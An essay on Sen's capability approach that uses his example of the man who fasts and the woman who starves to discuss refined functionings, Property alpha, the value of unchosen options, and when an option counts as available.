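# Fasting versus starving: why what people achieve does not show what they could have chosen

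## Sen's example of the person who fasts and the person who starves

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, has argued since the late 1970s that we should judge how well people live by what they are able to do and to be. This is known as the capability approach. One of its best-known examples appears in *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985), a pair of lectures he gave at Cambridge. Sen described a woman who starves because she is very poor and has no alternative, and a man who starves because he is very religious and chooses to fast. He asked his audience to assume that the two are equally undernourished.

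The example depends on the assumption that the two people are equally undernourished. A doctor who weighed them, tested their blood and wrote down their meals would record the same results for both. In Sen's vocabulary, they share an achieved functioning. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, and an achieved functioning is one the person actually has, as opposed to one she could have had. The two people differ in their choice sets, which contain all the alternatives each could have taken, including the one each took. If we look at food alone, the starving woman's choice set contains only going hungry, while the fasting man's also contains eating well.

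The difference between the man and the woman is whether they have a meal to refuse, not their motives. Suppose the woman shares his faith and would turn down a meal if a neighbour offered one. She now agrees with him about everything, including food, but she still isn't fasting, because she has no meal to turn down. Sen (1987) made the same point about the man in *Freedom of Choice*, the Marshall Lecture to the European Economic Association. If he loses the chance to eat normally, he may also lose the ability to fast: "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice."

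### Functionings, capability sets and two bicycles

Sen's 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities* defines a person's functioning as "what he or she manages to do or to be" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Sen on well-being*, 2011). People have many functionings at once, and may be fed and housed, for example, but not literate or in touch with their friends. Sen therefore considers the whole combinations of functionings a person could choose, and calls the set of these combinations the capability set. A family might be able to eat well or keep a daughter in school, but not both, and a list of separate abilities would not show this.

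Economists before Sen mostly compared lives by income or by utility, which they took to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal about her preferences. Sen objected to income because people with the same goods can differ in what they are able to do with them. In the Marshall Lecture he imagined two people with identical bicycles, one of them disabled, who have very different abilities to move about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses the term later writers settled on, "conversion factors", for the features of a person, society or surroundings that affect how well someone can use a good. People with large bodies or fast metabolisms, for example, need more food, and so more income, to be as well nourished as other people, and pregnancy and climate also change how much food a person needs. As an example of a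 social conversion factor, Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, quote Adam Smith's remark that a European day-labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen.

Sen used a different kind of case against utility. The disabled man may have come to terms with his condition and take pleasure in small mercies. A measure of happiness would then show little or no deprivation, even though he still cannot get about. In the Cambridge lectures, Sen described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has been made satisfied with his lot by social conditioning, for example through religion.

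That fits a little awkwardly with the example of the religious faster. Within two lectures, Sen treats religion once as something that can hide a deprivation from the person who suffers it, and once as the reason for a free choice. He does not discuss the tension. I doubt it is a contradiction, since a religious upbringing can plainly do either, but it makes the man's choice set harder to specify than it looks in the example. Whether he could really have eaten depends on what "could" means for someone with his convictions and his community.

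The example also shows that looking at achieved functionings does not fully remedy the shortcomings of income. Income misses what the disabled bicycle owner cannot do, which achieved functionings capture by recording how far each owner travels. But achieved functionings don't distinguish the two people who go hungry, and income might well have done better there, since lack of money is what confines the woman who starves. Sen needed something that worked in both cases, and the capability set does, because it reflects conversion factors and also contains the options that a person passed over. Basu and López-Calva say that an observer needs to know, at a minimum, the set from which a person was free to choose and the member of that set she achieved.

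### The example from 1985 to 1999

In the Cambridge version, Sen first said that it is "to a great extent, right" to judge living standards by achieved functionings. He then asked about a person who can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. If B, C and D disappear, has her standard of living fallen? Sen wrote only that it is "not absurd" to say so. He then used the faster and the starver to illustrate one way of recording the loss, which is to describe an achievement together with the alternatives to it. He called the result a refined functioning. A footnote refers readers to *Commodities and Capabilities* and to Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the text of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, for the fuller treatment.

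By the Marshall Lecture of August 1987, Sen has dropped most of his caution. He says that to fast is to starve when we have the ability not to. He also describes a man who prefers fasting, with food within reach, to eating normally, but who does not like starving when he could not eat anyway. Sen argues that losing the opportunity to eat is a "substantive loss" for this man, even though he would never have used it. This argument goes further than the Cambridge comparison because it relies on the man's own preferences rather than on an observer who values freedom.

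A year later, Sen (1988) used the example in *The Concept of Development*, a chapter in a handbook for development economists about why national income is a poor guide to development. He contrasted fasting with "willy-nilly starving" and added the notation x/S, for x chosen from the set S. He now used the comparison to assess whole societies as well as single lives, but admitted that it might not be possible to make much use of the idea in empirical work straight away. He returned to the example in two books for wider audiences, *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) and *Development as Freedom* (1999), and it has since become a standard way of introducing the capability approach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses it to explain why valuable options count whether or not people take them up.

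### Three claims that the example supports

Sen's example contains at least three lessons, though readers often take only one from it. A person can accept one lesson while rejecting another.

1. The man who fasts has more freedom than the woman who starves.
2. This difference in freedom matters.
3. Nobody can detect the difference from data on what the two achieved.

The claim that the man who fasts has more freedom is about the choice sets and implies nothing about their value. In the Marshall Lecture, Sen separated the extent of a person's freedom from its importance because he thought economists confused the two. In standard theory, the value of a consumer's budget set (all the bundles of goods she can afford) is the value of the bundle she buys. If every other bundle became unavailable, she would be considered as well off as before. Even if one accepts that, she would have fewer options.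 Sen calls it a non sequitur to infer from her unchanged purchase that her freedom is also unchanged.

The example makes it unusually easy to compare two people's freedom, because the man has every option the woman has and a good one that she lacks. Sen warned in Cambridge against measuring freedom simply by the number of options, since their quality also matters. When each person has options the other lacks, someone has to weigh those options against one another. The example avoids this difficulty, which is one reason it persuades so quickly and a reason not to expect real cases to be as clear.

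The disputed claim is that the difference matters. Sen defends it partly by arguing that people value choosing in itself, an idea he traces to Aristotle. G. A. Cohen objected that this rests on an "athletic" image of the person. Pettit (2001), defending Sen in *Capability and Freedom*, explains Cohen's charge that Sen's formulations, taken at face value, imply that life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of it, so that a comfort provided by someone else would hardly count. This seems to me too strong an objection to the Cambridge lectures, where Sen attached special importance to the life a person actually leads and gave the unused options only "some value too".

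For many purposes the dispute can be left open, because there is a second reason to care about the difference, which holds even if unused options are worth nothing in themselves. Reddy and Daoud's *Entitlements and Capabilities* connects the example to Sen's earlier work on famine, which examined how people establish command over food, whether by growing it, buying it or receiving it from the state, and how they fail to. The woman who starves has failed to establish that command, while the man who fasts has it and declines to use it. Giving the woman food or money will probably feed her, but giving them to the man changes nothing. So even an official who cares only about nourishment, and not about freedom, needs to know whether a person is fasting or starving.

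Sen stipulated that the person who fasts and the person who starves are equally nourished, so a record of nourishment has the same entry for each, and a longer or more precise record would not distinguish them. The same problem arises among well-nourished people. Reddy and Daoud mention a person whom someone force-feeds. Her record would match that of a person who sat down to dinner, but on the more natural reading of "command" she has no command over food at all.

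Sen's own use of statistics shows how people infer freedom from achievement in practice. In the Marshall Lecture he compared countries by life expectancy. South Africa had a national income per head of $2,340 in 1984 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China, at $310, reached 69 and Sri Lanka, at $360, reached 70. He presented these as differences in the freedom to live long, but conceded that the figures measure achievement. Inferring freedom from them requires an assumption about uptake, the share of people with an option who take it. Sen had to assume that nearly everyone who can live longer does. This assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the life tables.

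### Who has to tell the difference

Sen specifies the options each person has in his example. In practice, an observer who sees that a person lacks something has to work out from the evidence whether she declined it or never had the option.

Food is one of the easier cases, because few people who can eat choose not to for long. Counting every badly undernourished adult in a hunger survey as deprived will usually be right, except where people are fasting for religious reasons, dieting or on hunger strike. In the Cambridge lectures, Sen cited studies from India which found that rural girls were more undernourished than boys in the same village, and sometimes in the same family. He took this as a sign of sex bias. His interpretation is convincing, but it again depends on knowing that small children do not choose to fast.

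He also reported that Indian women used medical services systematically less than men, and here the gap is wider. According to the same evidence, women were ill more often, so a smaller need for doctors does not explain the figure. But the figure would look the same whether women disliked the clinics, their families kept them away, or they had no money for the fare, and these problems need very different remedies.

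The same problem arises in poverty statistics that count what households go without. Basu and López-Calva give the case of a man who stays in Poland and does not go to Florida. He may have preferred Poland, been unable to pay for the trip, or been refused a visa by the United States. Income data might identify him if he could not pay, but not if he was refused a visa. Similarly, a person without a paid job may have turned down several or never received an offer, and a government has to know which to decide whether she needs help and how to help her. Whether people have a job does not indicate whether they could have had one in the way that it does for food and survival, because many people have good reasons to refuse a particular job.

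Designers of computer systems face the same task when a system learns from what people bought, watched or clicked on. If a customer never bought a certain book, she may have seen it and passed it over, or the shop may never have shown it to her, and the list of her purchases is the same in both cases. The designer has an advantage over the hunger surveyor, because the shop chose what to display and could have recorded those options along with the sales.

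## Describing an outcome together with the options it was chosen from

A record of what people ate doesn't distinguish a man who fasts from a woman who starves, so the natural fix is to record the options they had as well. Sen's refined functioning, x/S, does this by describing x as chosen from the set of options S. In the Marshall Lecture, he worked out what follows. Suppose S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, and the person goes on doing x. An ordinary record shows x both before and after, but the refined record changes from x/S to x/T. These are different outcomes, because doing x with alternatives differs from doing x without them.

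For the man who fasts, suppose S contains two options, a proper dinner and an empty plate. He chooses the empty plate, and since he could have had the dinner, he is fasting. That night a thief steals all his food and savings. The next evening his set of options, T, contains only the empty plate. He loses weight at the same rate and perhaps says the same prayers, but he is no longer fasting, because there is no dinner to refuse. His outcome is now the same as that of the woman who starves, although nothing about his body or his convictions has changed.

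Sen points out that everyday language often has a word for the refined version of an act, such as "fast". "Boycott" and "resign" are similar. A person cannot boycott a shop where she could never afford to buy anything, or resign from a job she does not hold, because each act includes rejecting an option she has.

### Property alpha

Economists usually assume that a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, because otherwise they could not work out what she prefers from what she picks. Sen singles out one of these assumptions, which has several names, including contraction consistency and Property alpha. It requires that a person who chooses x from a set S also chooses x from any subset T of S that contains x. Sen's example in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) is that if the world champion at some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan.

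The rule follows if a person ranks the alternatives and takes the top one. If x ranks at least as high as everything in S, it ranks at least as high as everything in T, because everything in T is also in S. So a person who breaks the rule can't be taking the top item from one fixed ranking of those alternatives. Someone who orders fish from a menu of fish, beef and lamb, then switches to beef on hearing that the lamb has run out, seems to have no settled preference between fish and beef.

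The man who fasts can also break the rule that an option chosen from a larger set must be chosen from any smaller set that still contains it. Showing this takes three alternatives, because if removing the dinner leaves only an empty plate, he takes it as before and the rule holds trivially. If he can choose among dinner, thin gruel and an empty plate, he fasts by taking the empty plate. Without the dinner, he may well drink the gruel, since Sen describes him as disliking starvation when he has no option of eating normally. He then rejects the empty plate although it is still available. The gruel is an addition to Sen's example, but Sen did say that a person may lose the ability to fast when the chance of normal eating merely diminishes, which is the case where the rule fails.

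In Sen's other case, he might choose to read *The Times* over other papers and over reading none. If the government then insisted that people read only the "authentic" stories in *The Times*, he might pick up another paper, and if the government made that impossible, he might read no paper at all. Whether he chooses *The Times* over no paper therefore depends on whether he could read another paper. This is reasonable, because reading the paper he likes best is a different act from reading the only paper the government permits, even if every page is the same.

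On the refined description, neither man breaks Property alpha. An empty plate with dinner in the house and an empty plate without it are two different alternatives, so a man can want one and not the other. But nobody else can break Property alpha either. Every alternative is now labelled with its set, so an alternative from S never appears again in T, and a rule about alternatives that reappear never applies. Sen concedes that Property alpha "demands nothing at all" in this form. Even the diner, who chose fish from a menu of three dishes and beef from a menu of two, is now consistent, and he would have been just as consistent if he had chosen fish both times.

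When each item is labelled with the set it is offered in, any pattern of choices, however erratic, fits some ranking on which the person always chooses the best item available. For each set, the ranking only has to place the item she chose above the other items with the same label. Describing items this way therefore does not, by itself, predict what she will choose.

Predictions become possible again once we specify which feature of S matters. Suppose the man cares only whether the set contains a proper dinner. Then every set with a dinner in it is the same background for his empty plate, and Property alpha applies among those sets again. If he fasts when he could have had fish or lamb, he will also fast when he could have had only lamb. If he eats the lamb in the second case, the hypothesis about him is wrong. If the only food available is gruel, his choice may change. Sen says that predicting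 a choice may require taking note of alternatives the person will turn down. That seems right, but writing the outcome as x/S only includes those alternatives in the description, and the prediction has to come from a claim about the person.

The newspaper case also depends on the government's conduct, which x/S does not record. Suppose the other papers close for lack of readers, without any official involvement. The reader can again choose only *The Times* or nothing, and he may happily go on reading *The Times*. His options are the same as under the ban, but they were reduced for a different reason. Sen's reader had rebelled even before his options were reduced, when the government was only insisting and he could still get another paper.

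The man's choices at his own table cannot show whether he would mind losing the dinner he refuses. Every option in a set S is labelled with S, so nobody choosing from S can pick between x/S and x/T. An observer would have to see the man choose between sets, for example between a lodging with a kitchen and one without.

### Three ways of recording the options

Attaching the set to the outcome is one of several ways to record a person's options. Another, which Sen also proposes, is to leave the outcomes plain and add choosing to the list of things a person does, alongside eating and reading. The economist Erik Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, gives the example of exercising choice over what one eats. The man who fasts does this and the woman who starves does not. A third way is Basu and López-Calva's minimum, which records the set a person was free to choose from together with the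 member she achieved.

Sen thought that the difference between adding choice to the list of a person's achievements and building it into each outcome was more formal than substantive. Whether he is right depends on how we fill in the entry for choosing. A yes-or-no entry holds less information than x/S, which describes the outcome x together with the set of options S. A man who fasts beside a full larder and a man who fasts beside a sack of mouldy rice both choose what they eat, so both get a "yes", but x/S records their different options.

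Basu and López-Calva work out what a full entry for choosing would look like. They call eating, moving about and the like basic functionings, and they call choosing a supervenient functioning, meaning one whose content depends on the others. The level of choosing is the set of basic functionings from which the person may choose, so it cannot be a number. Typically she cannot choose this level, since she faces the same set whichever member she takes. If K is that set, then each thing she can choose is a pair (x, K), where x is a member of K. Anyone who learns that she chose (x, K) also learns what else she could have had. The pair (x, K) is equivalent to x/K, so a list that includes choosing, with the entry filled in properly, is a list of refined functionings.

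The set plus the achieved member also has the same content as x/S, since each can be worked out from the other. An evaluator using x/S values one thing, a fast or a starvation, but if she keeps the set and the achieved member apart, she has to say how much each counts. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, set up the problem in the second way. On the version of the capability approach they examine, a person's well-being is the value of a pair made up of the functionings she achieved and her freedom to choose them.

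The table gives the entries for four people, looking only at food, with u for undernourished and w for well nourished.

| Person | Achieved functioning | With choosing as a functioning | Refined functioning | Set and achieved member | Capability set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who fasts | u | u, chose | u/{u, w} | {u, w} and u | {u, w} |
| Woman who starves | u | u, did not choose | u/{u} | {u} and u | {u} |
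| Neighbour with the same larder, who dines | w | w, chose | w/{u, w} | {u, w} and w | {u, w} |
| Person whom someone force-feeds | w | w, did not choose | w/{w} | {w} and w | {w} |

All four people have different entries in the three middle columns. In the column for achieved functionings, the man who fasts has the same entry as the woman who starves, which is Sen's complaint. In the last column, he has the same entry as the neighbour who has just eaten.

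### Why the capability set alone leaves something out

The last column is a problem for the common claim that an evaluator who looks at capability sets gains information about freedom and loses nothing. The argument for this claim is that whatever a person achieved is in her set. The economist Marc Fleurbaey questions it in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006). The set contains the achieved functioning but does not show which of its members was achieved. An official who had only a complete list of every villager's capability set could not say how many villagers were hungry. Fleurbaey concludes that if we care about freedom and also want comprehensive information, we should look at refined functionings, meaning the pair of functionings and capabilities, rather than capabilities alone.

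Working out the achieved member from the set requires each person's ranking of the options, which the set does not contain. A defender of sets could reply that people take what is best for them, but that assumes they act on their ranking. Schokkaert notes that the case for the capability approach depends partly on its advocates' view that people do not always choose the functionings that would give them the highest well-being.

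Schokkaert also explains why the omission matters morally. If two people have the same set of options and one ends up with much less, an evaluator who looks only at sets must call their situations equivalent, and so hold each of them fully responsible for the choices he made. Schokkaert thinks this may be a very harsh position, given how thoroughly researchers have documented the limits of people's decision-making. Assigning responsibility gets harder over time, because old people's options depend heavily on what they did when they were young, and somebody has to decide how long they should bear the consequences of a mistake. One person may also have the larger set and still do worse than the other on every dimension. An evaluator who looked only at sets, or only at achievements, would never notice this conflict.

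Sen's answer, as Schokkaert reports it, is to define the set by a person's "actual ability to achieve", so that someone whose upbringing has left her poor at making decisions has a smaller set. This answers the objection that judging people's situations only by their sets is harsh, but it makes the sets much harder to draw up and still leaves out what people achieve.

An example from the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, shows why a description needs both the outcome and the options. A state with generous welfare rights may fairly ask the people who benefit to learn the main local language. Some will have learned it, some could learn it but have not, and some are unable to. A language test does not show whether someone who has not learned the language could have, and even a complete record of people's abilities would not show who had learned it. A fair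 rule treats all three groups differently, so the state needs to know what each person has done and what each was able to do. Robeyns adds that the distinction may sometimes be very hard to draw in practice.

Robeyns describes refined functionings as an attempt to bridge the gap between functionings and capabilities. An evaluator can look only at achievements, which are observable, and still learn about options, because choosing now counts as an achievement. This works in principle, but the man's choice still cannot be observed from what he eats. Schokkaert, who favours refined functionings for empirical work, admits that Sen's example assumes the surroundings contain enough clues to tell the person who fasts from the person who starves.

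### Whether rejected options should count

Someone can accept that a full description includes the rejected options and still hold that those options are worth nothing. Sen uses the term "elementary evaluation" for valuing a set only by its best or chosen member, as consumer theory does with a budget set. On this instrumental view, freedom is only a means to good things. Sen finds both this view and the opposing one, that freedom also has value in itself, on the left and the right. He attributes the instrumental view to Milton Friedman, who defended free choice chiefly for its "fecundity", and to the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who justified individual freedoms by the income and utility they would generate. He attributes the opposing view to James Buchanan on the right and Karl Marx on the left.

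Schokkaert shows that elementary evaluation ranks a small set of options above a large one whenever the small set's best option is better, even if that option is the only one in the set. A person with no choice at all would then have at least as much freedom as a person with many options. Elementary evaluation is hard to accept as a measure of freedom, though it is not obviously wrong as a measure of how well someone's life goes.

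Even on the instrumental view, an unused option can have value as long as nobody knows what the person will want. A man who fasts this week will probably want to eat next week, so a full larder is a kind of insurance. But if he fasts through next week too, then on the instrumental view the food he left alone has no further value once that week is over.

Sen thinks that something remains, both because choosing has value in itself and because the man who wants to fast loses something when he no longer can. The man's loss is the stronger reason, but it covers fewer cases. Refusing dinner is part of his fast, so he cannot carry it out if there is no dinner to refuse. By contrast, a woman who has porridge every morning can go on doing so when her shop stops selling muesli. If she has lost anything, it is because choice matters for its own sake, and the fasting example does not support that claim.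 Many people who find Sen's example convincing may be agreeing only that some acts need an alternative.

Sen also notes that refinement lets an evaluator go back to valuing a set by its chosen member, because that member is now x/S, which already includes the extent of choice. Sen and the economists he criticises could therefore accept the same formula, but they would still disagree about whether u/{u, w} is worth more than u/{u}.

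Few people who value choice think that every option matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams, commenting on Sen's Cambridge lectures, contrasted the capability to choose another new brand of washing powder with the capability to appear in public without shame. Robeyns agrees with him that we should distinguish them. The notation x/S, meaning outcome x chosen from the options S, does not make this distinction, because any change in S makes x/S a different outcome. This is true whether a shop adds another washing powder or a hungry woman gets the chance of a meal.

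It is surprisingly difficult to do better without passing judgement on the options themselves. Basu and López-Calva present a theorem by Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu about a person who has preferences over pairs (x, A), where x is her choice and A the set she chose it from. Three conditions apply to her preferences:

1. Adding the same new option to the sets in two pairs does not change which pair she prefers.
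2. When she chooses x from a set of two, she does not care what the other alternative was.
3. For every x, there is some set from which she would like choosing x less than choosing it from the set of everything.

Together, these conditions imply that, for any given x, she cares only about the number of options. By the second condition, choosing x over y is exactly as good for her as choosing x over z. For example, fasting when she could have had a good dinner is exactly as good as fasting when the only alternative was a bowl of sawdust. Adding the same options to both sets, one at a time, keeps them equally good, so any two sets of the same size that contain x are equally good. If going from one option to two were no improvement, then by the first condition going from two to three would be no improvement either, nor would any later step, and the set of all options would be no better than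 any other set. The third condition rules this out, so every extra option must make her better off.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Xu had reached a similar result about sets alone in 1990. One of their conditions was that all sets with a single member offer the same freedom. Schokkaert recounts Sen's reply, in which a woman wants to walk home from the office. In one situation she may hop home on one leg but not walk, and in another she may walk but not hop. She vastly prefers to walk, so it is strange to say that she has no less freedom when she has to hop. Sen concluded that the quality of the options has to count, and that judging it requires somebody's preferences. Schokkaert says it is not settled whose preferences to use. The candidates include those she has now, those she may have later and those a reasonable person in her situation could have. In their recent book, Pattanaik and Xu prove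 that making even moderate allowance for differences in people's values conflicts with compelling criteria for comparing their freedom.

Replying to Williams, Sen agreed that some capabilities are basic. But, as Robeyns quotes him, he thought the idea was useful mainly for setting the cut-off below which a person counts as deprived, and less so for ranking people's living standards. That limited use is enough for telling whether someone declined a thing or never had it. An official looking for deprivation can start with food, shelter and schooling and leave out washing powder.

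G. A. Cohen questioned whether choice is relevant at all. In "Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods, and Capabilities" (1993), he argued that goods do things for people that are neither pleasures nor exercises of an ability. Food nourishes a baby, for example, though the baby chooses nothing. Cohen called such states "midfare", because they come between having goods and getting utility from them, and he accused Sen of using "capability" both for these states and for the freedom to reach them. The baby's refined functioning is w/{w}, the same as that of someone who is force-fed, but nobody thinks the baby's nourishment is worth less because she had no alternative.

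Sen replied by widening the notion of freedom. When a government rids a district of malaria, the inhabitants get no new decision to make, but they get a life they would have chosen, and Sen counted this as a gain in their freedom. This is plausible for malaria but fits badly with fasting, because a devout woman with no food also has the outcome she would have chosen. If that were enough for freedom, she would be as free as the man with the full larder. Sen can therefore use the idea of getting what one would have chosen to supplement x/S, but he cannot replace x/S with it without giving up his own example of fasting.

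"Is More Choice Better than Less?", a 1982 article by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, argues that more choice often is not better. Choosing takes time and information. A new option can also make a person answerable for not taking it, and other people may press her to take it. Suppose a landlord offers the woman who starves a daily meal if she renounces her religion, and she refuses. If a meal on those terms is a real option, which is a separate question, her set of options has grown. But she is no better fed, and she has lost the sympathy of neighbours who can now say that she goes hungry by choice.

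In *Inequality Reexamined* Sen granted that extra choice can confuse people and make their lives more wretched. He argued that in many such cases one freedom grows at the expense of another. Having to make many trivial decisions, for instance, takes away the option of a quiet life, so the person's options have not simply increased. This is a good answer for trivial decisions. Applied to the landlord's offer, it would be that the woman has lost the option of going hungry without blame. But one can always find a lost option of this sort by describing options finely enough. Doing so every time would make it true by definition that more freedom never hurts, and the claim would then have as little content as Property alpha has for refined outcomes.

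### Kim's Sunday at home

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagined a man called Kim who decides one Sunday to stay at home rather than go out. In one version of the story he does so undisturbed. In another, thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten him with severe punishment if he leaves. Kim spends the day where he would have spent it anyway, and Sen asks whether he has lost any freedom. He distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is about what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which is about whether he makes the decision himself. The thugs clearly damage the process aspect. Whether they also damage Kim's opportunity depends on what we include in the outcome. He still has what he wanted if the outcome is only being at home, but not if it is choosing freely to be at home. Sen preferred the wider description, which he called a comprehensive outcome,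 and Schokkaert uses that term interchangeably with "refined functioning".

But the process involves more than the set of options. Suppose a flood, rather than a gang, makes it impossible for Kim to leave. He has the same single option as he would if the gang were certain to stop him, and he ends up in the same place, so x/S is the same in both cases. The difference is that the gang has wronged him. The reader of *The Times* reacted to a difference of this kind when he resented a ban but not a bankruptcy.

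Whether Kim could have gone out is a separate question from why he stayed in, and the difference is clearer if he does not know about the thugs. If they are waiting round the corner to push him back inside, but he spends the day reading as he had planned and never finds out, then he could not have gone out, but the thugs are not the reason he stayed in. John Locke made this point in the seventeenth century with a man who wakes in a locked room, finds himself in company he has longed for, and stays willingly. The reverse can happen too. Kim may be free to go out, but spend the day at home only because his brother has switched off the alarm clock and he sleeps all day.

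Basu and López-Calva face a formal version of the problem of the sleeping Kim. If a person prefers z to x, she will never choose x when z is also available, so it is unclear what the pair (x, {x, z}) could describe. If it means that someone forces x on her, then "choosing" is probably the wrong word. They suggest keeping only the pairs in which x is at least as good for her as everything else in the set. This removes the problem from the theory, but an observer who finds a person with x cannot assume that her case meets this condition. Anyone who writes x/S claims both that the members of S were open to the person and that she ended up with x because she chose it, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, an old man who forgets to eat, with food in the cupboard, is undernourished and could have had dinner, but he is neither fasting nor starving for lack of food.

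The example of the unseen thugs also shows that a person can lack an option she would have declined anyway, so the division between Sen's two people is less sharp than it seems. Kim could not have gone out, and would have chosen not to. Likewise, the devout woman has no food, and would decline it if she had some. An investigator who found that she had no access to a meal would be right to record her as deprived, but wrong to predict that she will eat when one arrives.

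## Deciding when an option counts as available

An investigator who records a person's options as x/S must first decide which alternatives belong in S. Sen assumed that the man had a meal he could eat and the woman had none. In a real village, some people could eat in one sense of "could" but not in another, and whether they count as fasting or starving depends on which sense the investigator uses.

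A legal right to eat is not enough to make eating an available option, because the woman who starves has that right. As Schokkaert notes, people also need the economic means to feed themselves. A better test follows from the standard definition of a capability, which Robeyns explains as a genuine option, meaning that if we choose it, we should also enjoy the result. On this test, an undernourished person could have eaten if she would have got food by choosing to eat. The test classifies both of Sen's people correctly, because the man who fasts would eat if he chose to, while the woman who starves would go hungry whatever she chose.

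Locke used much the same test in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He wrote that a prisoner whose chains are off and whose cell is open is "perfectly at liberty, because he may either go or stay, as he best likes". But the test leaves out what the person would have to give up to take the option, whether she knows about it, whether she is capable of choosing it, and what happens if other people choose it too. An assessor has to settle these points, and the answers affect who counts as fasting and who counts as starving.

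### What the option would cost

Locke's prisoner could leave his cell but stays because the night is dark, the weather is bad or he has nowhere else to sleep. Locke thought none of this made him less free. If the consequences of choosing an option never make it unavailable, then a woman on hunger strike with a tray of food by her bed could eat, although she would have to give up her demand. So could a believer whose neighbours would beat him for eating during a fast, and the woman from the last section whose landlord offers her a daily meal if she renounces her religion. An assessor who follows Locke would say that all three are declining food.

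Many people would accept this for the hunger striker and reject it for the believer. Robeyns gives a reason in an example about work. Two groups of women are fit and able to commute to a city that has jobs for them. In one group's community, men hold all the power and aggressively remind women that their place is in the house. These women need far more courage to take a job, so Robeyns says their capability to work is much smaller, and may be "virtually nonexistent" if the burden is excessive. She also reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, from a 2003 paper, that difficulties and penalties can both burden a person's access to an option. The believer's beating is a penalty in this sense.

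However, if every drawback of eating counts, Sen's own example fails. The religious man also loses something by eating, because he breaks a fast that matters to him. The more devout he is, the greater the loss, so the most sincere faster would count as starving. The assessor therefore has to ignore drawbacks that come only from the person's own reasons for refusing, and count those that somebody or something else attaches to the option. The beating that the believer's neighbours would give him for eating counts, and so does the renunciation that the landlord demands in return for a meal. Nothing like this is attached to the hunger striker's tray, since a prisoner without a cause could eat from it and lose nothing. If the hunger striker is demanding medical treatment that the prison owes her, she is deprived of treatment, but she is still fasting.

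This rule is imperfect. The religious man may believe that God will punish him for eating, and to him that penalty is as external as a beating. The assessor still has to treat it as part of his refusal, or she will class devout people who fast as starving.

A researcher also has to decide how bad the consequences of taking an option must be before it counts as unavailable. Sen's formula, which Robeyns quotes from his Arrow lectures, defines positive freedom as what a person can do "taking everything into account", but it sets no threshold. Robeyns discusses people who care for a relative because nobody else will, and says that they have a real choice only if they could stop without paying "an unacceptable price", such as leaving the relative without proper care. She doesn't say who decides what is unacceptable. She warns that researchers can apply conditions like this in first-person or ethnographic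 work but mostly not in large surveys. A survey could at least record the consequences along with the option, so that "could eat, but his neighbours would beat him" isn't reduced to a yes or no.

### What the person knows

In the passage that Peped's *Extract 2* reprints, Locke describes a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that he is locked in. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

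Suppose a man goes without food, believing that there is a dinner in his larder, but mice ate it on the first day. Every evening he decides not to eat it. An assessor who goes by his beliefs will count him as fasting, but one who goes by the facts will count him as starving, because he had nothing to eat.

Whether to go by the man's beliefs or by the facts depends on what the record is for. Someone judging his devotion should go by his beliefs, because in his own mind he has made the same sacrifice as a man with a full larder. But someone deciding where to send food should go by the facts, because the man will have nothing to eat when he ends his fast.

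A test based only on the facts can also count too many options as available. A woman may go hungry because she thinks she has no way to get food, although a relief office two streets away would feed her if she applied. Since she could get a meal by applying, the test counts her among those who declined. That seems wrong. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to every number in it, but we wouldn't say that he can open the safe. Similarly, a meal should count as available only if the woman knows how to get it or could reasonably find out.

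Pettit covers the case of the woman who doesn't know about the nearby relief office. On his view, as Robeyns reports it, a person's access to an option may be burdened subjectively, when he believes he can't reach it. Robeyns does not say whether such a belief removes the option from the person's capability set or only makes it harder to use. Sen's "everything" presumably includes ignorance, but the formula doesn't settle the matter. It is safest to record facts and beliefs separately, because the man with the empty larder needs food, while the woman only needs someone to tell her about the relief office.

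### Obstacles inside the person

Locke also describes a man whose arm jerks in a convulsion and strikes a friend. Locke wrote that nobody thinks the man free in this, because he can't stop the movement by willing it. The obstacle is inside his body, but it is easy to recognise because it bypasses his will.

Anorexia is a harder case. People with this illness restrict what they eat, often out of an intense fear of gaining weight, even when they are dangerously thin. A woman with anorexia may have a full plate in front of her and a family begging her to eat. If she chose to eat, she would eat, so the simple test classes her with the man who fasts. But the test only covers what would happen if she chose to eat, and the illness affects the choice itself.

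On some theories of freedom, the woman with anorexia could have eaten, because only external obstacles count. Robeyns describes one such concept, freedom as opportunity, from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and thinks it too narrow for capabilities. Sen explained that taking everything into account includes "internal limitations" as well as external restraints. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capability approach, separates a person's inner readiness to do something from the outside conditions that let her do it, and calls the two together a combined capability. Robeyns illustrates this with a woman who is able to walk but can't go for a walk because the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative. The woman with anorexia has the outside conditions but lacks the inner readiness. For Sen and Nussbaum, then, it is reasonable to say that she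 could not have eaten, although she needs treatment rather than a delivery of food.

If inner obstacles can make an option unavailable, religious conviction may be one of them. A man with a strict upbringing might be unable to bring himself to eat on a fast day. Robeyns discusses this problem using work by the economists Miriam Teschl and Laurent Derobert. If people arrive at their religious identity by rational deliberation, we will judge someone who harms his body for his religion differently than if his identity leaves him little room to choose. In her view, each user of the capability approach has to settle this with a theory of identity, though the evidence supports some theories better than others. The answer matters for Sen's example because a man whose religion left him no choice would not be fasting in Sen's sense.

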